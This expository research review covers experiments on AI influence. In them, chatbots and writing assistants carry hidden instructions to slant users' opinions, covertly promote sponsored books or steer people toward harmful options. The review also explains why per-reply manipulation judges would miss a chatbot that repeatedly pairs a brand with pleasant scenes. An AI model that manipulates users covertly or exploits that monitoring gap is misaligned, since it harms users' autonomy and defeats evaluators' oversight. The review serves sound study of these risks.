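Some researchers have pointed to weak correlations between implicit measures and self-reports as a sign that the tasks reach something unconscious. The average correlations in the reviews run from 0.12 to 0.36. But noise in either measure lowers a correlation:

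observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.50 for the IAT and 0.80 for the rating, the observed correlation will be 0.60 × √0.40, or about 0.38. Measures of closely related attitudes can therefore seem to have little in common. Averaging over everyone in a region cancels out much of this measurement error. Corneille and Gawronski, in another passage that Toffalini quotes, say that regional averages on the two kinds of measure correlate at up to 0.94. This fits the view that the measures largely overlap, but it does not prove that they are interchangeable, because averages can agree even where individuals differ.

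The two kinds of measure also differ in ways unrelated to awareness. On a rating scale, participants might rate "Brennick" in general, while in an IAT they see particular bottles and must answer quickly. Corneille and Gawronski therefore recommend matching the two tasks in everything but the instruction. In an AMP, for example, all participants can see the same pictures and symbols for the same length of time, while some judge the symbols and others judge the pictures. Any difference in the results then can't be due to the format.

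### Whether people know what influences them in the AMP

The AMP seems to offer more direct evidence of unconscious influence. Its inventors argued that the picture affects participants' judgement of the symbol, even after a warning, because they do not notice the effect. Bar-Anan and Nosek challenged this in *Reporting Intentional Rating of the Primes Predicts Priming Effects*, finding larger effects among people who said afterwards that they had deliberately rated the pictures they were supposed to ignore.

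Keith Payne, who led the task's development, and others replied in 2013 that people invent such intentions afterwards to make sense of their answers. In one of their experiments, participants could skip a trial if they felt the picture was influencing them, and the effect was about as large as in the standard task. FORRT's *Intention Invention and the Affect Misattribution Procedure*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this experiment. Hughes, Cummins and Hussey did not reproduce the result, finding a significantly larger effect in the standard task than in the version with a skip option.

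Hughes, Cummins and Hussey also found larger effects when participants said the picture had influenced their answer than when they said it had not. The difference was very large in *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults* (2026), a small study of 27 people. When pictures appeared for 75 ms and participants reported an influence, they called the symbol pleasant 92% of the time after positive pictures and 4.5% of the time after negative ones. When they reported no influence, the figures were 79% and 77%. When pictures appeared for 425 ms and participants reported no influence, the gap between positive and negative pictures rose to 15 percentage points.

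Defenders of the AMP explain this pattern differently. Someone who sees a kitten and then calls a symbol pleasant may report that the kitten influenced her only because she notices that the two match. In experiments designed to test this explanation, the pattern also appeared when participants judged whether the picture had influenced somebody else, and when they saw the picture only after the response. Awareness could not have produced the effect in those cases. Reports of influence on single trials therefore cannot show whether the AMP can work without awareness.

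The instructions and answer options also affect the scores. Eder and Deutsch (2015), in *Watch the target!*, led participants to believe that each nonsense symbol was a real word with a correct answer, and gave them feedback on supposed errors. The pictures still influenced their judgements, but less than usual and less reliably. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* proposes that participants simplify the task to "Is it pleasant, yes or no?" and use the picture to answer. In three experiments, small changes to the answer options cancelled or reversed the effect. An evaluator comparing two chatbots therefore needs to use the same AMP wording in both groups.

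Even if researchers settled whether people notice the AMP's pictures influencing their judgements, that would not show whether a user knows what the chatbot did. She may realise that a picture of Brennick made a symbol seem pleasant without knowing why she likes Brennick. Or she may remember all the chatbot's beach scenes without noticing that the picture affected her judgement of the symbol.

### Facts move the scores too

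Several theories from the early 2000s held that implicit attitudes change slowly, mainly through repeated experience of things appearing together, while stated facts change only the attitudes people report. If those theories were right, a shift on an Implicit Association Test (IAT) would be good evidence that association had caused it.

The experiments do not support such a sharp division. Descriptions of pairings can shift IAT scores more than the pairings themselves. Kurdi and Banaji also describe a 2015 study in which participants formed a favourable implicit attitude to a man from a hundred statements about his behaviour. Learning one extremely negative fact about him, for example that he was a child molester, then reversed that attitude.

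Suppose a third version of the chatbot never mentions holidays but tells users that an independent laboratory found Brennick purer than its rivals. Users who believe this will probably favour Brennick on an IAT as well as in their ratings. An IAT score reflects their resulting evaluation of Brennick, whether it came from an association with beaches or from the laboratory's finding.

The timing of the test can also change which method looks stronger. Kurdi and Banaji found that the effect of statements on IAT scores faded quickly, even within a single test, whereas the effect of pairings remained stable after a 15-minute delay. However, a researcher could not treat a stable effect as a sign of association. Kurdi and Banaji suggest that people may remember conclusions they draw themselves better than conclusions someone gives them, which would make the effect of pairings last longer even if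 it depended entirely on reasoning.

Even when a chatbot uses pairings, an IAT doesn't isolate the effect of association, because people's beliefs about a pairing also affect their scores. A user who concludes from the beach scenes that good hotels serve Brennick may get the same score as one who simply feels warmer towards the name.

### Uses in a manipulation test

Implicit measures withstand these criticisms best when they are used to compare randomised groups. A user who is unusually slow at switching between sorting rules is as likely to be assigned to the printer group as to the holiday group, so Schimmack's objection about shared methods has less force here than in research on differences between individuals. The meaning of a score of zero also matters less, because an error in the neutral point would shift both groups' scores equally and leave the difference between them unchanged.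 Blanton and others have argued that the race IAT's true neutral point lies about half a standard deviation above zero, so that the test overestimates how many people prefer white faces. Greenwald and colleagues reply that it was almost exactly zero in the 36 studies mentioned above.

Even with random assignment, an unfamiliar brand can look disliked on an IAT because people sort unfamiliar things slowly. If the comparison chatbot never mentioned Brennick, the holiday group could score higher just because they knew the name. The printer chatbot avoids this by mentioning the water as often as the holiday chatbot does. Greenwald and colleagues also advise giving participants some training with new categories before the test, which would help with Tarnwell too.

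Implicit measures can also help check for demand effects. A user can easily raise her rating of Brennick to please a researcher, but to raise her IAT score on purpose, she would have to think of slowing down in one of the two combined tasks. Greenwald and Lai report that few people discover this by themselves, though most can do it when someone explains how. They also report no evidence that people can fake a score by speeding up. The AMP may be easier to control. When researchers paid people to conceal their preferences, the average effect shrank, and some participants reduced theirs to almost nothing.

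If both ratings and IAT scores rise in the holiday group, deliberate politeness becomes a less likely explanation. But Corneille and Lush describe a subtler demand effect that could raise both, in which a cooperative participant's attitude really changes. If only the ratings rise, users may have been trying to please the researcher, or the IAT may have been too noisy to detect a real change. If only the IAT scores rise, the evaluators should repeat the experiment and try a direct rating with the same pictures before concluding that users were hiding anything. Corneille and Gawronski still see a role for implicit measures in specific kinds of research, according to PsyPost's *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*. Using one to supplement a good self-report is a modest role of that kind.

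A single IAT cannot show whether one user has been influenced. With a standard deviation of 0.45 between people and a reliability of 0.50, the error in one person's score has a standard deviation of 0.45 × √0.50, or about 0.32. A user who scores 0.40 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.0. Comparing her scores before and after the conversation does not help, because both contain errors. Averaging more tests reduces the error. Greenwald and colleagues report that the average of eight IATs, taken over two years, had a reliability of 0.89. But an average over two years measures a person's settled attitude, and would make a change from one conversation hard to detect.

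Implicit measures also cannot prove that an influence was unconscious. A user whose IAT score has risen may know that she likes Brennick, remember the beach scenes and suspect that they affected her, so researchers still have to ask her what she is aware of.

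## Experiments in which AI text slants or promotes

In most experiments on AI influence, an AI system writes slanted arguments or promotes a product, and researchers measure what people think or choose. These experiments show that AI text can shift attitudes and choices, and that many users don't notice the slant. They are weaker evidence that AI text can influence people without offering reasons, because the text usually contained plenty of them.

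### Writing assistants that take sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word or ignore it. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

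Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 SD with the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD with the critical one. Both shifts are less than half the average effect in laboratory studies of pairing, but those studies usually start with neutral targets, whereas most people already have an opinion of social media.

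Jakesch and colleagues asked participants separately about the assistant's slant and its influence. Those who disagreed with the assistant were more likely to notice that its suggestions were unbalanced (30%, compared with 10% of those who already agreed with it), but less likely to think it had affected their argument (about 20%, compared with 34%).

To work out who had agreed with the assistant, the researchers asked people at the end what they had thought before the discussion. The assistant had shifted these answers too, by 0.14 SD. Some people apparently remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, much like the students who reported no change in their view of faces they had come to like. People who misremember their original opinion are unlikely to notice that it has changed.

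Several of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people, which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, all meant to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without the assistant. On a five-point scale, people who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote unaided. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list.

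In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who used a slanted assistant, this time based on GPT-4, moved towards its position, and the control group did not move. Neither warning some participants about the bias before they wrote nor telling others immediately afterwards reduced the shift.

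Most people who saw slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most completely rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. The experiments are good evidence that attitudes moved and that most users did not realise it, but they did not test whether the change lasted.

### How writing could change the writer's mind

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, but that it had something to do with people writing in a more biased way. Psychologists have several explanations for how writing something can lead a person to believe it. According to *cognitive dissonance* theory, a writer who has argued for testing feels uncomfortable if she does not believe in it, so she adjusts her attitude to match what she wrote. According to *self-perception* theory, she infers her attitude from her own behaviour, concluding that she must support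 testing because she wrote three sentences in favour of it. A third explanation, *biased scanning*, is that writing brings arguments for one side to mind, and she is still thinking of them when she answers the survey.

Only some of these explanations involve influence without reasons. With biased scanning, the writer thinks of more arguments for testing than against it, and her attitude reflects them. With self-perception, she treats her essay as evidence of what she thinks, which misleads her because the assistant prompted part of it. With dissonance, her attitude changes even though she has learned nothing new about testing.

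The static list was meant to rule out new information as the explanation, and it does show that how people receive arguments matters. But people can easily skim a list, whereas a writer has to decide whether to use a suggestion that appears in the middle of her text, so she may take in more of its content.

About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. This counts against any explanation that requires people to adopt the assistant's wording. But these participants had seen the suggestions, which may have influenced what they wrote. They also chose not to accept any, so the comparison with unaided writers is not randomised.

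Jakesch and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that information explains the whole effect. Their assistant influenced people's writing from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually, and most people were unaware of the slant. Neither reason is decisive. Even the first sentence could reflect an argument, since a single suggestion can contain one. People can also find an argument convincing without noticing that the assistant never argues for the other side.

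The suggestions contained arguments. Judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the GPT-3 assistant suggested supported the intended side. These arguments may also help explain why the later warnings failed, since someone persuaded by an argument may see no reason to abandon it just because it came from a biased source. An assistant that worked by association would instead complete a sentence about a holiday with "and we opened a cold Brennick", without making any claim about the water.

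Mor Naaman, a co-author of both papers, calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That description fits the view that manipulation is hidden influence, but the experiments don't settle whether this is manipulation if the term means influence without reasons.

### What AI assistance does to a text's readers

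An assistant can also change how writers come across without being told to take sides. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to rate their agreement with political proposals, list some reasons and write a paragraph giving their opinion. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the person's own text. Participants could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

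About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On 100-point scales, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and slightly less angry. The distortions were about half as large when the AI started from the writer's full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons.

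Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably reduce the exaggeration. Generating several drafts and automatically selecting the one that best matched the writer's position cut it by about half, but only 49% of writers then preferred the AI version to their own, compared with 59% without this correction. The qualities that made a text seem extreme also made it seem clear and confident, which writers liked.

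Röttger and colleagues tested whether these differences affect persuasion by asking 7,996 new readers for their opinions before and after reading a paragraph. AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and there was no reliable advantage where AI had changed that impression least. The researchers conclude that the extra persuasion comes specifically from the distortion.

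This resembles framing, since the writer's position is supposed to stay the same while the wording changes, but the information changed too. Readers rated the AI paragraphs as 23.4 points more informative, the largest difference on any of the 100-point scales. AI also changed impressions most when the person's own writing was weak, so the high-distortion paragraphs were probably being compared with poorer human ones. Readers may have responded to better arguments as much as to a more confident tone.

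### AI summaries among product reviews

Framing can also depend on where AI text appears. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI summaries of Amazon reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary followed by four customer reviews or the reviews followed by the summary. They rated the product on a five-point scale at each stage.

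The researchers took real summaries and reversed their judgements, so a camera with fast autofocus in one version had slow autofocus in the other. The table shows how far a summary moved attitudes towards its own judgements, calculated from the researchers' published model for someone whose earlier rating was average.

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
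| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, although this may partly be due to the rating scale. If people already liked a product after reading the seller's description, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

Summaries also had more influence when they came first, whereas reviews were about equally influential in either position. This difference need not be irrational, because a summary read second may repeat what the reader has just learned, while reviews read second may add details that the summary left out. The main analysis measured how far ratings moved after each source, so it does not show how much the order changed people's final opinions.

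Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27%. The researchers see this as a sign that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. The evidence is indirect, because a source can change someone's mind without being the one they found most helpful. Participants did have some sense of what had influenced them, since they ranked the more influential source higher for about two-thirds of the products.

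These summaries gave reasons, such as slow autofocus or poor battery life. The experiment therefore shows that the same reasons can have different effects depending on where they appear, not that people changed their minds without being given reasons.

### Sponsored books in a shopping chat

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured choices as well as opinions. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular eBook readers each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The system randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books should have been no better on average than the others, and people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time.

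Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. There were five versions:

* **Search:** sponsored books appeared at the top of the results, without a label.
* **Chat with placement:** the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally.
* **Chat with persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
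* **Persuasion with labels:** the chatbot did the same, but participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels.
* **Hidden persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take one dollar instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The last column shows the percentage-point change in the share who kept their book.

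| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

Using a chatbot instead of a search engine made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade users more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book, and the results did not differ reliably between the five models. Labels and a warning reduced the share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Hidden persuasion was less effective, but still much more effective than placement alone. The labelled and hidden persuasion groups took part in February 2026 and the other three in January, so comparisons between the two experiments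 are slightly less secure than those within each.

### What the detection scores measure

Detection accuracy depended on both noticing bias and identifying the sponsored books. Participants first said whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who had then named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. With open persuasion, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%. With hidden persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored.

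So most people who noticed the steering could tell which books the chatbot was promoting. The low scores mainly reflect how few people reported any steering.

These scores call for caution because the group with labels averaged only 35.1%, even though the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote some books and the labels showed which ones. Many had presumably seen the labels but did not consider the chatbot biased. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people may not have connected a book's sponsored status with how the chatbot described it. If so, some participants in the other groups may also have noticed the sales talk without thinking of it as bias. Asking whether the chatbot had seemed especially keen on certain books might have revealed more awareness.

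Few people in the experiment reported bias, but some may have noticed something without reporting it. This difference matters for disclosure laws, because people who learn from a label that a book is sponsored may still trust the chatbot's comparison of it with other books.

### What people did after the debriefing

In each group, between 30% and 39% of participants initially kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the groups did not differ reliably. Salvi and colleagues infer that persuasion created genuine conviction, because people could easily have given up a book they did not want. But most people in every group preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. In this test, persuasion did not make people noticeably less attached to their choices, though few were strongly attached to begin with.

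The fall of about 5 percentage points after the debriefing is small relative to the whole group but larger relative to the people the persuasion had influenced. Suppose that 35% of the hidden-persuasion group kept their book, and that this rate was the same for sponsored and other books. Since 40.7% of the group chose a sponsored book, about 14% of the group chose one and kept it (0.407 × 0.35). If the whole fall came from these people, about a third of them gave up their book after the debriefing.

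That is a limiting case, because some people with unsponsored books may also have changed their minds. But the small fall does not show that most people who had been steered were content with the result. Keeping a book also does not show that the original influence was harmless, since a person might decide she wants to read it anyway.

### How much of the effect came from reasons

Salvi and colleagues also analysed what the chatbots wrote. They identified eleven strategies, six for praising books and five for putting people off them, and had three language models check all 1,207 conversations with persuasion for each one. They counted a strategy as present only if all three models found it. The list has no separate category for fear, guilt or urgency.

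In the group with open persuasion, the models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They also more often explained why a sponsored book suited the user's tastes (65 points), made plausible claims about its reputation that could not be confirmed from the catalogue (43 points), and cited its popularity (33 points). Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

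The models also made other books sound worse by adding more warnings and reservations (55 points) or by giving flat descriptions that offered no reason to be interested (42 points). Among models told to hide their persuasion, the gap in flat descriptions shrank to 8 points, and the gap in references to the user's tastes fell by about half.

The researchers then tested which strategies predicted the choice of a sponsored book. Warnings about other books had the strongest link, at 20.9 percentage points for a change from equal treatment to always using them for other books and never for sponsored ones. Flat descriptions followed at 18.9 points, and references to the user's tastes at 11.8. Multiplying each figure by how often the models used the strategy in the open-persuasion group gives a rough idea of how much it might have contributed:

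0.55 × 20.9 + 0.42 × 18.9 + 0.65 × 11.8 ≈ 27 points

Persuasion raised the share choosing sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points compared with placement alone, so these three strategies could account for most of the effect if each one caused the choices it predicted. But the researchers did not vary the strategies at random, and a user already leaning towards a sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to say more about why the book suited her.

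Even if the calculation is right, it does not show that 27 points came from reasons. "You liked slow-burning mysteries, and this is one" is a reason if it is true, and a warning that another book starts slowly may be one too. But flat descriptions of the alternatives leave out what might have favoured them. The system had picked the sponsored books at random, so a fair comparison would have favoured them only about a fifth of the time. The models were therefore giving people a selective case, even when each statement in it was true.

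Superlatives and emotional language come closest to influence by feeling alone. They did not predict choices, but this is weak evidence that they had no effect, because the models used them for almost every sponsored book, leaving too few conversations without them for comparison.

The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the effect would remain if the chatbot gave no reasons. To find out, researchers would have to control what the chatbot says about each book instead of letting the model choose its strategies.

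### Experiments closer to association

Searches of the research literature up to November 2026 found no experiment that measured how much people liked something after an AI mentioned it alongside pleasant or unpleasant material, without making any claims about it. Several studies have some features of such an experiment.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) is closest in form to the Brennick chatbot. It compared a chatbot without advertisements, one that worked targeted advertisements into its replies, and one that also labelled them. Participants believed the study was about chatbot personalities. After three minutes of free use, they said whether they thought the chatbot was advertising to them or trying to manipulate them. The researchers wanted to know how people judged the chatbot and whether they noticed the advertisements, not whether they came to like the products.

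*Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of feeling more directly by having 344 people talk to an optimistic or pessimistic chatbot that asked for donations to an animal charity. Before the conversation, some saw a happy AI-generated picture related to the cause, some saw a distressing one and others saw none. People trusted the optimistic chatbot more but did not give more to the charity. Those who saw no picture gave the most. The donations were fictional, so people could be generous without spending money. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a warmer conversation will change what people do.

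A supportive conversation can also affect attitudes to AI itself. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one for such a conversation in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. But roughly two-thirds of participants had preferred AI at the start, so most of the gap seems to come from people becoming more willing to talk to a stranger after doing so, rather than more willing to talk to an AI.

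In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal. The conversations didn't need to include an argument for using AI to give users a reason to change their minds, because a helpful conversation is evidence that the next one may be helpful too. In the shorter experiments, people did rate AI as more supportive and less judgemental after talking to it. AI itself is therefore a poor target for a test of association, because users learn what a chatbot is like by using it. A mineral water would be a better target, because a cheerful conversation about something else tells users nothing about it.

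Implicit measures are rare in this research. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) used an Implicit Association Test with more than 1,200 people to see whether text from ChatGPT could weaken the association of women with family and men with careers. Some participants read stereotypes followed by neutral replies. Others read the same stereotypes followed by replies that gave contrary facts, or pointed out that anyone can have the trait. A control group read about topics such as hiking and pets.

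The replies had little effect overall. Bias fell in some groups, such as older men, and rose in others, especially younger women. With so many possible subgroups, such patterns can easily arise by chance, so another study would need to confirm them. The replies also mixed association with argument. A reply stating that women make up 47% of the US workforce gives a fact but also associates women with work. If it changed someone's score, the test could not show whether the fact or the association was responsible.

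Images can create associations without making a claim. *Online images amplify gender bias* reports that people who had looked at online images implicitly associated men with science more strongly than a control group did. Their scores were not reliably higher than those of people who had seen text, and the images were not AI-generated. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 100 people saw either fractals or images from the AI image generator Stable Diffusion, then judged who looked like a financial manager. This experiment is close to attribute conditioning, but it measures a stereotype rather than liking. People may also treat such images as evidence of what financial managers usually look like.

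*Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) measured how quickly people responded to statements about gender, some taken from Google's autocomplete function, but measuring response times does not by itself make a study a test of implicit attitudes. The study tested whether telling people that the content came from AI made a difference, and found that overall it did not. It did not test whether the statements changed anyone's attitudes.

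Nobody has shown that a chatbot can make people like a product just by mentioning it alongside pleasant things. Laboratory experiments make this plausible for unfamiliar brands, but most of them presented pictures, words or sounds in quick succession. Chatbot users read whole sentences while trying to get something done. They might pay too little attention to the brand for the pairing to affect them, or they might trust the chatbot and take each mention as a recommendation. No experiment has tested which of these happens, whether users would notice, or whether any liking for the brand would last a few weeks.

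## Developers' manipulation tests and audits of what models write

Google DeepMind included a manipulation test in its documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, and Akbulut and colleagues later published the full design and more of the results. The Brennick chatbot would probably pass this test, because the test counts signs of pressure within single replies and measures opinions only on the topic under discussion. Auditors would have to compare many replies to find repeated pairing, and they still wouldn't know whether it changed users' minds.

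### Google DeepMind's experiment, step by step

Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they said how much they supported a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but can leave people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

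Chance then decided what happened next:

* **Cards:** participants read cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved.
* **Hidden goal:** participants discussed the topic with Gemini, which had secret instructions to win them over to one side without inventing facts or deceiving them.
* **Hidden goal and tactics:** Gemini also had instructions to use specific manipulative cues.

After at least five exchanges, participants gave their opinion again and received two requests. The first was for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or speaking to an adviser. The second involved a cash bonus. Participants could donate some of it to a campaign group, stake it on the investments they had chosen, or give it up for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

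The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side counted as having switched if they crossed the midpoint. These percentages come from the published counts and odds ratios:

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
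|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
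| Health | Gave up bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, talking to Gemini changed far more minds than the cards did, and in policy it changed somewhat more. In health, Gemini without the tactics strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model stiff on medical topics, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on those topics.

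The health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users and strengthened 58% of beliefs, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions and strengthened only 17%. Gemini may therefore have looked more influential in finance partly because the cards there were weak.

The effects on money were smaller, and only the one in finance was statistically reliable. That effect is also hard to interpret, because a conversation could have raised the amount staked just by making participants more confident. They were staking the bonus on their own final choice of investments.

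Results from India differed reliably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons combined all three groups, including the people who read cards, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give up a bonus rather than how easily AI persuades them.

### Three times as many cues, but similar results

The efficacy results above measure what happened to participants. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model read Gemini's replies and look for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, disparaging an outside group, casting doubt on the user's sources of information, and casting doubt on the user's own perception.

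When Gemini was instructed to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative cue. When it was given only a hidden goal, 8.8% did, so it sometimes used these cues without being told to. If replies with cues were spread randomly across conversations, 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one with the instructions (1 − 0.697⁵) and 37% with only the hidden goal (1 − 0.912⁵). Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

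Both rates come only from the policy studies, because the researchers had checked the judging model only on policy conversations. In those studies, having more than three times as many cues made no reliable difference to any outcome. A moderate effect is still possible, though. The share of people who switched sides was about 3 percentage points higher with the tactics, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points lower to 10 points higher.

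In finance, the instructions to manipulate raised the share of strengthened beliefs from 42% to 49%. In health, they raised both belief outcomes, but for strengthening this only made Gemini as effective as the cards. They did not reliably change what participants signed up for or did with their money in any of the three subjects. Gemini presumably used more cues in finance and health when told to manipulate, but nobody counted them, so these results cannot show how the number of cues relates to the amount of change.

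Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure propensity and efficacy separately, and the policy results support this. Gemini could use facts and arguments in both groups, which may explain those results. If facts and arguments accounted for most of the persuasion, as in the UK AI Security Institute's study of 19 models, a few appeals to fear would add little.

Some cues may backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for having tested many of them. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

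On a five-point scale, participants in the policy studies rated Gemini's balance at 3.7 when it had only a hidden goal and 3.5 when it also used the tactics. They rated its helpfulness almost identically in both cases, at about 4.2. The tactics apparently made the slant slightly easier to sense, but people can find a chatbot a little one-sided without realising that it has secret instructions.

### Why the judge would miss Brennick

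The judging model agreed with outside experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with non-expert raters on only 57.3% of borderline replies. People also disagreed with each other about the borderline replies. When experts labelled a small number of them, their agreement with the non-expert raters was slightly below zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with the judging model was 0.15.

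False alarms probably do not explain most of the 8.8%. In simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone reach a decision, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies. False alarms might be more common among replies that argue for something, but they would have to be several times as common.

More accurate judging would not help with the Brennick chatbot, because the eight cues are all things a reader can find within a single reply. A recipe that ends with olives, bread and Brennick on a terrace contains no threat, guilt or deadline, so the judge would correctly mark it as free of all eight cues, and the next hundred replies too. Any influence would come from how often Brennick appears beside pleasant things across replies, and how rarely other waters do. A test that scores each reply separately and adds up the results would give this chatbot a propensity of zero.

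Disparaging an outside group is the cue closest to pairing, since it links a target with bad qualities. But it usually does this through claims about the group, which a reader can question.

The efficacy half of the test could detect a shift in liking for Brennick if evaluators asked about it. In the DeepMind studies, participants knew the topic of the conversation and gave their opinion on it beforehand. But when someone asks a chatbot to shorten an email, the conversation isn't about mineral water, so evaluators would have to know or guess the target in advance and hide the question about it among others.

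### Hidden goals in advice about money and emotions

The comparison group also determines what an experiment can show. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared manipulative chatbots with a helpful one. Its 233 participants received imaginary problems, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

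One version of GPT-4o had the goal of helping people. A second had a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option. It earned 100 points if they chose that option, 50 if they chose any other harmful option and none if they chose the good one. A third version had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

On the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the hidden-goal chatbot and 13% with the helpful one. On the financial problems, the rates were about 61% and 28%, though the paper's abstract gives 36% for the helpful chatbot. The list of strategies made no clear difference to these rates.

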